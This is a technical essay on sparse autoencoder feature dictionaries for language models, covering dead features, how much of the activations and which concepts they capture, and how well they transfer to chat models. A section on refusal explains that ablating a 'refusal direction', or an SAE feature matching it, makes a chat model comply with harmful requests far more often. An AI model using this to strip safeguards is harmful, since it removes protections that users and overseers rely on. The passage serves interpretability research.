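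Some definitions deliberately count rare features as dead. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include features that activate "extremely rarely". They mention 0.01% of inputs as a possible threshold but warn that it should depend on the case. This threshold would be a poor choice for a very wide dictionary, because the features' firing frequencies add up to L0, the average number of features active per token. With an L0 of 50, at most 500,000 features can be active on 0.01% of tokens or more, so the threshold would count at least 52% of the features in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 1,048,576 as dead, even if they all worked perfectly.

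### No activation, no gradient

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If a feature is silent on every token in a batch, its activation is zero, so slightly changing its decoder direction would not affect the reconstruction. A slight change to its encoder row would change its score, but if the score stays below the cut-off, the activation stays at zero. The reconstruction error therefore has a slope of zero with respect to all of the feature's weights, and the training step leaves them unchanged. If the feature is silent on every batch, its weights stay the same until training ends.

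JumpReLU's artificial slope helps only a little, since a feature whose scores never come near its threshold gets no signal from it.

Features can stop activating during training. Barez et al. attribute this to a sparsity penalty that is too strong before features have become useful enough to outweigh it, and to competition from features that have already captured the common patterns. Developers try to introduce sparsity gradually. He et al. found that when K was fixed from the beginning, some Llama Scope features did not activate until halfway through training, so they started with K equal to the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream and lowered it to 50 over the first 10% of steps. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall et al. raised the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 50,000 steps.

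### Features that are dead before training starts

A feature can also be dead from the outset. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) report that the same SAE settings left almost no features dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They found that most of the damage was present before the first training step, although they had expected unusual activations to disrupt training gradually.

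The cause is a large constant part in the activations. Let μ be the mean activation vector over all tokens. The score of a feature with encoder row w, before any biases have been learned, is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. In an example from Simon and colleagues, one dimension is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets a constant +10, which outweighs the contributions of the other dimensions, so it fires on every token. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Only features with a weight very close to zero on the large dimension can respond to the text.

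They measure how far the constant part dominates with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension and the bars stand for the length of a vector. The share of dead features follows from γ in a few steps. Encoder rows start as random directions of length 1. In a space of d dimensions, the constant part of the score therefore varies from feature to feature roughly as a normal distribution with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. For a typical token, the varying part has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d. Over N tokens, the largest value of the varying part is about C standard deviations, where C is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. For 100,000 tokens C is about 4.26. A feature is dead if its constant part is so negative that even this largest value can't lift the score above zero, and the share of features for which this holds is

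Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number of dimensions cancels out. The choice of N matters little too, since C only rises from 3.72 to 4.75 between 10,000 and a million tokens. At γ = 1 the formula gives practically no dead features, at γ = 5 about 20% and at γ = 10 about 34%. The limit is 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean.

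That formula covers features whose scores are always negative, which Simon and colleagues call dead-by-ReLU. In a TopK dictionary a feature can have positive scores and still never be among the K largest. If γ is high, much the same features win on every token, namely those that point most strongly along the mean. For a dictionary of n features, the share of dead features is then about

Φ(t − C/γ), where t is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability K/n.

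With K = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42, and at γ = 5 about 94% of features are dead at the start. The formula also suggests why starting with a large K might help. With 32,768 features and the same γ, it gives 98% dead for K = 50 but 62% for K = 4,096, the value Llama Scope started from.

Simon and colleagues tested the account on artificial activations with γ values they chose, and the share of dead features rose steadily as γ increased. They then computed γ for 454 combinations of model and layer. Its rank correlation with the share of dead features at the start was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. The formula for death by ReLU somewhat overestimates the number of dead features in layers with occasional extreme values. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest value of the varying part was typically 8 standard deviations rather than 4.3, enough to activate features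 that the formula counts as dead.

Only 87 of the 454 combinations come from language models (GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT), and these were the easy cases. Simon and colleagues could avoid dead features entirely on every language model for which they trained SAEs. The severe cases were models of proteins, genomes and images. Simon and colleagues did not test Gemma or Llama, and their analysis leaves out the deaths that sparsity pressure causes in JumpReLU dictionaries such as Gemma Scope. Their result is strong evidence for one cause of feature death, but that cause may explain few of the dead features in the Gemma and Llama dictionaries.

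The SAE can prevent this kind of death by subtracting the mean from every activation before encoding it, which removes the constant part of the score. At the start of training, this mean-centering reduced the share of dead features from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On Evo1, a genome model in which 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance, about 58% of features were still dead after training with mean-centering. Few features align with those four directions, so few score high enough for TopK to select them. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in all directions removed these deaths as well.

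The two newer open suites, from He et al. for Llama 3.1 and McDougall et al. for Gemma 3, initialized all biases to zero instead of mean-centering, so any constant part of the activations was fully present at the first step. He et al. nevertheless report that dead features were rarely a problem, which suggests that the constant part is modest in Llama once the start-of-text tokens are left out. Measuring γ for each layer would test this and take little compute.

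### Bringing features back during training

A dead feature receives no gradient, so it can recover only if something else changes. In the artificial experiments of Simon and colleagues, features that died because others outscored them in the TopK selection usually came back within about 200,000 steps, as the higher-scoring features weakened during training. Features with permanently negative scores could recover only as the SAE's shared bias, a vector that it subtracts from every input, learned the mean. At γ = 20, the bias had covered about 90% of the distance to the mean after 2 million steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had covered 50–70%, and 75–90% of all features were still dead.

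Researchers have devised several ways to speed this up. Resampling, from 2023, periodically gives dead features new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traced a collapse in reconstruction quality on the language model SmolLM3-3B to resampled features that had kept their old thresholds. Every run that also reset the thresholds stayed stable, while the others became partly or fully unstable. Ghost gradients, another early method, compute a reconstruction from the dead features alone and use its error to give them a training signal.

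The most common remedy today is an auxiliary loss known as AuxK, which comes from OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Let e = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. AuxK takes the dead features with the highest scores, lets them produce their own reconstruction ê of this error, and adds

α‖e − ê‖²

to the loss, typically with α = 1/32. The dead features then have something to learn from, and what they learn is by construction what the rest of the dictionary misses.

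AuxK can greatly reduce the number of dead features. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, trained TopK dictionaries of 9,216 features on text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. With K, the number of features allowed to be active at once, set to 64, 29.4% of features never fired on the training texts or queries. AuxK reduced this share to 0.4%, though the share with AuxK varied a lot between the three training runs. Raising K also reduced the share of dead features, to 14.1% at K = 128 and 4.1% at K = 256 without AuxK.

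Simon and colleagues found that AuxK gives no gradient to dead features with negative scores, because it first applies ReLU to those scores. It helps mainly by keeping other features' scores from becoming permanently negative while the TopK competition settles. On ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead features at the end of training from about 75% to about 25%, where it levelled off. Mean-centering kept the share near zero.

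### Rates in the open dictionaries

Many features in large early dictionaries were dead. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which studied Claude 3 Sonnet, reported about 2% dead features in a dictionary of 1 million, 35% in one of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million, each over a sample of 10 million tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. It reported up to 90% dead features without countermeasures, but only 7% in its largest dictionary, of 16 million features, with AuxK and each encoder initialized as a copy of the decoder.

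For Llama Scope, He and colleagues considered it satisfactory if about 10% of features were silent over 100,000 tokens, and used this figure to guide training. This is a target, not a measured rate for each of the 256 dictionaries, and they say it may be higher for larger ones. They did not use an auxiliary loss. They say the 10% includes both extremely rare features and possible training failures. A sample of 100,000 tokens is too small to tell the two apart, and some of these features would almost certainly fire in a sample of 10 million.

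Identifying dead features requires a larger sample when the dictionary is wider. Simon and colleagues found that the share of dead features stopped falling at about 100,000 examples, but their dictionaries had 8,192 features and a K of 64, so the average feature fired about 780 times in a sample of that size. The average feature would fire about 38 times in a Llama Scope dictionary with 131,072 features, and about 5 times in a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features and an L0 of 50. Since most features fire less often than the average, many working features in the widest dictionaries would not fire at all.

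The highest figure for Gemma 2 comes from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), which found that dead features make up as much as 29% of some SAEs. Its lists of dead features came from Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which the features of many public dictionaries fire. Neuronpedia's sample had 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. Because 29% is a maximum, most of the Gemma 2 dictionaries in the study may have far fewer dead features.

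There seems to be no measured rate of dead features for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues plot firing frequencies but don't give the share of features that never fired. Their sample of about 51 million tokens is large enough for a useful estimate, since a feature's never firing on that many independent tokens rules out a firing frequency above one in 17 million.

| Dictionary | Share of dead features | Sample | Highest frequency still plausible for a silent feature |
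|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | about 10% (target) | 100,000 tokens | 1 in 33,000 |
| Gemma Scope, some SAEs | up to 29% | probably Neuronpedia's 3.2 million tokens | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | not published | 51 million tokens (frequency plots) | 1 in 17 million |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 16 million features | 7% | 10 million tokens | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet, 1, 4 and 34 million features | 2%, 35% and 65% | 10 million tokens | 1 in 3.3 million |

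The last column assumes independent tokens, so the true limits are looser. The rates in the table also can't be ranked against each other, because the samples differ in size and sequence length. A feature has 32 times as many chances to fire in a sample of 3.2 million tokens as in one of 100,000, so the Llama Scope figure would fall if the count were repeated on Neuronpedia's scale. But features that need a long context don't fire on Neuronpedia's short sequences.

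### Reviving features listed as dead

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether features listed as dead can fire. They sampled 1,850 of these features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, covering all layers and both the residual stream and the MLP output. They had no activating texts to start from, so they looked at which tokens each feature's decoder direction makes the model more or less likely to produce. From these tokens they built about 1,600 prompts per feature. Google's Gemini wrote 150 of them as sentences that fitted a description of the feature. Each of the other 1,450 was a start-of-text marker followed by a random combination of 1 to 32 of the tokens. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

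The prompts revived 491 of the residual-stream features (62%) and 85 of the MLP features (9.1%). Of the revived features, 73% fired on a prompt containing only the start marker and one other token, and 12% fired on one of Gemini's sentences.

So most of the residual-stream features in the sample were not dead in the strict sense. If 29% of a residual-stream SAE's features were on the list and they revived at the same rate as the sample, only about 11% of the dictionary would remain silent. For an MLP SAE, the figure would be about 26%. The features that stayed silent may not be dead either, because the method depends on the model's vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that it may struggle with features that are hard to put into words, such as those that track a token's position.

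Reviving a feature doesn't show that it means anything. Their best example of a meaningful one is feature 64628 in the residual stream at layer 23. Its output tokens seemed related to video games and players, and it fired on a sentence about player agency, choices and branching narratives. When they forced the feature to a high value, the model wrote about game tutorials, game updates and the football game FIFA 22, but also about a night of bowling. Both the ordinary sentence that activated the feature and the feature's effect on the output fit the subject suggested by its output tokens.

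The typical case is weaker because a start marker followed by a single word is unusual input for a language model. Each text has only one token in that position, usually a common opening word, so Neuronpedia's 25,000 sequences would rarely have had a word like "goalkeeper" there. A feature that fires on this prompt might respond to the word wherever it appears, or it might respond to the model's unusual activations at the beginning of a text, in which case we learn very little from the word. Testing the same word in the middle of normal sentences would distinguish these explanations.

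With 1,600 prompts per feature, some of them random strings of up to 32 tokens, a feature could fire by accident on an activation unlike anything in the SAE's training data. If prompts made for other features revived it just as often, its own output tokens would not explain the revival. The steering results don't rule this out, because they test the decoder. A feature's decoder direction can push the model towards writing about games even if its encoder never detects a game. I would call a revived feature meaningful only if it fired on new, natural texts about its supposed subject and not on similar texts about other subjects.

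A feature listed as dead in a dictionary for Gemma or Llama may be wasted, or it may activate only on text that the test sample didn't include. Dead features are usually considered useless. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, treats them as wasted capacity and a sign of training problems. This is reasonable with artificial data, because the experimenter knows every underlying feature and can generate as many examples as needed.

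### What dead features do to a percentage

Many studies report the share of a dictionary's features that are active on some set of texts, dividing by the dictionary's full width. Dead features lower this share because they count towards the width but never fire. If 400 of 16,384 features fire on a set of legal texts, the share is 2.4%. But if 29% of the dictionary is dead, only about 11,630 features could have fired, and the share among those is 3.4%.

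This matters most in comparisons between dictionaries. Suppose legal texts activate 5% of the live features in two dictionaries, one with 10% dead features and the other with 29%. As shares of the full width, the results are 4.5% and 3.6%. The only difference is how many features died, but one model or layer would appear to use a fifth less of its dictionary for law. Within a single dictionary the problem is smaller, because both sets of texts have the same denominator, which cancels out of their ratio. But dead features still inflate a measure of agreement that counts features that are inactive on both. If two languages agree on 95% of features by such a measure, 29 of those percentage points may come from dead features.

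A dictionary's full width is also a poor measure of how much it can represent. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one ESM3 feature that identified them well. A mean-centered dictionary of 2,048 features covered 100 of them, while an uncentered one of 8,192 covered 73.

Dividing by live features instead requires deciding which features are alive, and the texts being compared are a bad basis for that decision. If we call features dead because they did not activate on our English sample, a Finnish text may activate features missing from the denominator. A large and varied reference sample, separate from the texts being compared, avoids most of this problem. Barez and colleagues recommend that studies report the percentage of dead features next to the reconstruction loss. The percentage is only useful together with the number of tokens, the kind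 of text and the cut-off used to calculate it. Studies should also report the raw number of active features beside any share, so that others can divide by a different total.

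## Coverage: what a feature dictionary captures and what it misses

Even a dictionary without dead features can miss much of what a model represents. "Coverage" can mean the share of the activations that the SAE reconstructs, the share of concepts that have their own feature, or the range of texts on which the dictionary works well. Developers usually report reconstruction because they can measure it without knowing any of the underlying features. People who count features mostly care about the other two kinds of coverage, and a dictionary can do badly on both even if it reconstructs activations accurately.

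### How much of the activation the SAE rebuilds

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the mean activation, μ:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²).

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 32 features per dimension and an L0 (average number of active features per token) of 160. Explained variance was 0.85 at layer 12 of Gemma, 0.89 at layer 19, and 0.81 at layer 16 of Llama. JumpReLU and BatchTopK versions scored the same. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported explained variance of at least 0.65 for the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active features per token. More active features generally improve reconstruction, so explained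 variance should be reported with L0.

Explained variance gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If one direction carries 90% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs only that direction scores 0.9. Delisle and Tan's work on massive activations suggests that such lopsided layers occur in language models.

Loss increase instead measures how much worse the model's predictions get when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations at one place and the rest of the model runs on the result. The model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. An average loss increase of δ therefore multiplies the geometric mean of p by e^(−δ).

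On general text, a dictionary for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B had an L0 of 63, an explained variance of 0.81 and a loss increase of 0.28, which cuts the typical probability of the right token by 24%. Although this makes the model clearly worse, the same result can be reported as "97% of the loss recovered". That percentage uses a very weak baseline, in which all the model's activations at the dictionary's layer are set to zero and its loss is about 9.7 higher than normal.

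### Why errors in the residual stream cost more

Lieberum and colleagues measured both scores for the Gemma Scope dictionaries on about two million tokens. Explained variance was roughly the same for SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but the loss increase was consistently higher for the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

The likely reason is that the residual stream is the only route from earlier layers to later ones, while a single attention or MLP step adds a vector that is usually small compared with the total. Suppose that vector has 2% of the residual stream's variance. An SAE that leaves 20% of the vector's variance unexplained introduces an error of only 0.4% of the residual stream's variance. An SAE on the residual stream with the same score of 0.8 introduces an error of 20%, fifty times as much. Lieberum and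 colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, but it fits their observation that replacing the whole residual stream with its mean harms predictions far more than replacing one layer's output with its mean.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE errors are far from random noise, which means a feature count can't simply ignore them. They studied 329 dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each one, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error vector e = x − x̂ from the original activation x, with e ≈ Bx. They used 150,000 tokens for fitting and another 97,000 for testing. Across the Gemma dictionaries, B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A similar linear readout predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length for most layers.

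We would expect a linear error if the dictionary lacks certain directions altogether. If the SAE never reconstructs a direction u of length 1, its error always contains (u · x)u, which is a linear function of x. Part of the linear error could also come from shrinkage, since Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But shrinkage alone would make the predicted error point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

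The rest of the error, which B can't predict, seems harder to remove. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, wider dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. If this trend continues, no dictionary will be wide enough to eliminate the nonlinear error in those layers. In other layers, it fell somewhat with width. Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the dictionary hasn't learned. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error of one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability, as judged by a language model. Both differences are in the expected direction but are too small to show that the two parts differ in kind.

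Some of the error could also come from the encoder, which may pick the wrong directions even when the dictionary contains the right ones. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of the same decoder directions, using the same number of active features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

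The limit on active features could account for some of the nonlinear error. An SAE with an L0 of 60 has to drop whatever the model represents beyond the 60 or so strongest contributions. Which contributions it drops varies from token to token, so the resulting error is not a linear function of the activation. Adding entries to the dictionary doesn't change the limit. The nonlinear error did shrink when L0 was higher, as this explanation predicts, so some of it may consist of ordinary features that the SAE dropped to stay within the limit.

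When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The errors are also concentrated on particular tokens, which are mostly the same for wide and narrow dictionaries. If one set of texts has more of these tokens than another, its list of active features describes the model's activity less completely, and a wider dictionary may not remove this difference.

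### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries were by looking for features for members of known categories, such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Concepts that occurred more often in the data were more likely to have their own feature, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, and tens of individual streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

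The borough result shows that a very large dictionary can lack features for information the model has. But the middle layer, where the SAE was trained, may not have a separate direction for every missing borough. The model might represent some of them there as combinations of more general properties, or compute the names in other layers.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes a similar gap for San Francisco, where the same research found features for some neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. The paper also cites a rule of thumb from that research that reliably capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may take a dictionary with a billion features. By the same rule, a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 features would reliably include only concepts that occur at least once in about 16,000 tokens,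 and one with 1,048,576 features only those that occur at least once in about a million. This extrapolation is rough because Claude 3 Sonnet is a different model and its SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty.

Frequency matters so much because the training loss averages squared error over tokens. If a concept adds a vector of length a to a share p of tokens, a feature that captures it reduces the average squared error by about pa². Suppose a dictionary already has a feature that fires on one token in 1,000. Splitting it into two more precise features might remove a further 2% of a² each time it fires, which would reduce the average error by 0.001 × 0.02a² = 0.00002a². A new feature for an equally strong concept that occurs once in a million tokens would remove all of a² each time, but reduce the average error by only 0.000001a². Splitting the existing feature would therefore reduce the average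 error 20 times as much as adding the new one. Lieberum and colleagues raise the same concern about wide dictionaries, which may use their extra features for common combinations of existing features instead of new concepts.

Rare concepts also give the SAE few examples to learn from. The narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared about four times.

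Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean unexplained variance, while Muhamed and colleagues use it to mean rare concepts without features. A rare concept contributes so little to the variance that a dictionary could lack features for thousands of them and still score well on explained variance.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations to measure what share of the underlying features an SAE finds. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each as a true feature. For every sample, they switched each feature on or off independently, gave the active ones strengths that varied moderately around 1, and added the scaled directions together. On average, 20 features were active in each sample.

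They then trained four kinds of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), each with 3,200 entries and a target L0 of 20, so that each dictionary had the right size and sparsity. To measure recovery, they computed the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest decoder direction.

In the simpler version of the test, all features appeared equally often, in 0.625% of samples. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 active features per sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The benefit of a strict limit is a little surprising because the true number of active features varied from sample to sample.

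The second version made some features far more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. Frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

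In this setup, an SAE can score this well despite such poor recovery because rare features contribute little of the variance. Every feature has the same range of strengths, so its share of the variance is nearly proportional to its frequency. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE that found every feature in the more common half and none in the rarer half would lose almost nothing on explained variance.

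### How far the test applies to real models

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their true features are independent, but the properties of real text are correlated. They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. As a check, they trained the same four kinds of SAE on *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial features are correlated. The table gives explained variance and the average similarity between each true feature and its closest match, for two limits on the number of active features.

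| SAE | Explained variance, 20 active | Similarity, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Similarity, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The problem found in the main experiment also occurs at higher explained variance. That experiment reached only 0.71, compared with 0.81–0.89 for the real Gemma and Llama dictionaries, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached 0.89 on the benchmark with an average similarity of only about 0.5.

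Another objection is that the artificial space is crowded. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, many combinations of directions can approximate the same vector. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so it would be equally crowded only if about 460 underlying features were active on an average token. The real number is unknown, but if it is much lower, recovery may be easier in Gemma than in the test. TopK recovered equally frequent features almost perfectly, so crowding did not make recovery impossible, but it may still explain why the other methods reached a wrong solution.

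TopK's lead may be a product of the artificial data. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen weights came close to fully trained ones on standard tests, just as the other kinds did. The results on artificial data therefore don't show that a TopK dictionary for Llama has found 43% of the model's features, or that Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries have found 8%. They do show that an SAE can have the right size and sparsity, rebuild most of the variance, and still miss most of the features, so high explained variance isn't enough to establish that a dictionary is nearly complete.

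### Specialised dictionaries for rare concepts

If missing features are mostly rare ones, training on text where they are common should help. Muhamed and colleagues tested this on physics text, starting from an existing SAE with 16,384 features for layer 12 of the first-generation Gemma 2B. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to search a general collection of web text for similar passages, retrieved 13.9 million tokens, and continued training the SAE on them. They compared the result with the same SAE trained further on the whole web collection.

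Gemma predicted the text of physics papers better when the specialised SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations than when the general SAE's did at the same L0. Retrieval by meaning, which compares vector representations of passages, worked better than retrieval by shared words, especially on physics questions in a different format from the papers. The specialised dictionary also had more features that promote rare physics terms. Muhamed and colleagues counted a term as captured if it was among the ten tokens that some feature's decoder direction makes most likely. This standard is lenient because it doesn't test whether the feature fires when the subject comes up.

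They also changed the loss so that badly rebuilt tokens count for more. If L₁ to L_N are the losses on the N items in a batch, ordinary training minimises their average, while their version minimises

(1/t) ln[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N].

For t near zero this is the ordinary average, and for large t it approaches the largest single loss. The change encourages the SAE to learn rare concepts as well as common ones, but its features separate concepts somewhat less precisely. In another experiment, on the small model Pythia-70M, specialised SAEs helped remove gender information from a classifier of professions, and accuracy rose by 12.5% for the group classified least accurately.

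Specialisation needs a seed text, so it works only for gaps that someone already suspects. It also makes feature counts harder to compare. The physics dictionary has as many entries as the general one, but more of them cover physics, so a physics text may well activate more distinct features in it even though Gemma is the same.

### Which texts the dictionary suits

A public dictionary is also specialised to the text its developers trained it on. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much their SAEs increased the language model's loss on different parts of the Pile. The increase was smallest on DeepMind's mathematics exercises and largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The researchers suspect that the SAEs did well on the mathematics because it is formulaic, and poorly on Europarl because they were trained on mostly English text.

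That explanation is plausible, but the loss increase also depends on how sensitive the model's predictions are to errors in its activations. Even when its activations are somewhat wrong, the model may predict the next symbol in a formulaic exercise with high confidence, but be less confident in a language it predicts less well. Measuring explained variance for each language would help separate the two explanations. Without that measurement, a lower feature count on Finnish than on English text could come from Gemma itself or from a dictionary with few features for Finnish.

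Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. Lieberum and colleagues found that error in the residual stream at a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B was close to zero on the first few tokens, rose quickly and then levelled off. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text for this reason. Scores from short prompts may therefore overstate how well a dictionary performs on long documents.

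### From base models to chat models

Lieberum and colleagues tested how well base-model dictionaries work on a chat model. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, then reconstructed its activations with two sets of SAEs, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did, but the difference in explained variance was larger. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds a few chat-specific ones with little effect on the next token. If so, the loss increase underestimates what a base dictionary misses in a chat model.

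On the users' prompts, inserting a base SAE sometimes lowered the loss. Chat training rewards a model only for its replies, so the model can get worse at predicting what users write, and a reconstruction that resembles the base model's activations may improve those predictions. A low or negative loss increase on prompts is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary covers a chat model well. The transfer also sometimes fails outright, as it did for the Gemma 4 dictionaries Tawfeek tested.

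### Why training data decides whether refusal appears

Refusal of harmful requests is a good test of coverage because researchers can find it in a model's activations without an SAE. They average a chat model's activations at the end of many harmful requests, then subtract the average for harmless ones to get a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the activations makes the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

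Researchers compared two dictionaries for the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, the small model mentioned above. Each had 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens, with identical settings. One used the Pile, formatted as chat messages, and the other used real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The standard scores were somewhat better when the training text matched the test text:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss increase |
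|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The difference was much greater for refusal. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the conversation dictionary. That feature fires at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. Removing its direction from the model reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. In the Pile dictionary, the feature that differed most between harmful and harmless requests often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second fired on line breaks and in texts about chemistry.

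The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The experiment used one small model and one ReLU SAE for each combination of model version and training text, so the size of the effect could differ in Gemma or Llama. But the result gives some reason to distrust Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on questions about refusal, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on ordinary pretraining documents with chat markers added. The Gemma Scope 2 chat SAEs, trained on conversations with the model's own replies, should be a better choice.

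### When no feature turns up

Suppose someone searches a dictionary for a feature for X and finds none. How much this should change our view depends on how likely the dictionary is to have a feature for X if the model does represent it. Call that probability c. Assume also that the dictionary never has a feature for something the model does not represent. If we gave even odds at the start, the probability that the model represents X is then

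(1 − c) / (2 − c).

At c = 0.6, roughly the rate for London boroughs, failing to find a feature for X lowers the probability that the model represents X from 50% to 29%. At c = 0.08, the rate for three of the four SAEs on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the probability drops only to 48%. If we were already 90% sure that the model represents X, for example because it answers questions about X correctly, failing to find a feature at c = 0.6 would leave us 78% sure.

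A search for a concept can also miss features that exist. The dictionary may spread the concept over several features, as with refusal in the Pile dictionary, or a more specific feature may have absorbed part of a general one.

A more direct way to look for X is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the full activation, on labelled examples with and without X. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared how well probes and SAE features detect whether Gemma 2 recognises that a question is answerable. Probes on the residual stream did better than the SAE features within each kind of data, so the activations held information that the features did not isolate as well. The SAE features carried over inconsistently to other kinds of data. A successful probe shows that information about X is present, though the model may not use it.

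The absence of a feature for a concept is stronger evidence that the model doesn't represent it when the concept is common in the SAE's training text, when several dictionaries of different widths lack such a feature, and when a linear probe trained on plenty of examples also fails to detect the concept. Even then, the model could represent the concept at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

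## Whether one feature stands for one concept

A concept that a dictionary captures may still lack a feature of its own. Anyone who counts "features about law", or how often "the law feature" fires, assumes that each concept has one feature and that each feature stands for one concept. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, make this one-to-one match the formal goal of an SAE. Its features should be "atomic interpretable units", parts that an explanation need not divide further. This goal requires a dictionary of the right width, with as many features as there are concepts. If there are fewer, some concepts share a feature or have none, and if there are more, the extra features are dead or repeat what others represent. The right width depends on how finely we divide concepts, and nobody knows it for any layer of Gemma or Llama.

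### Splitting and merging

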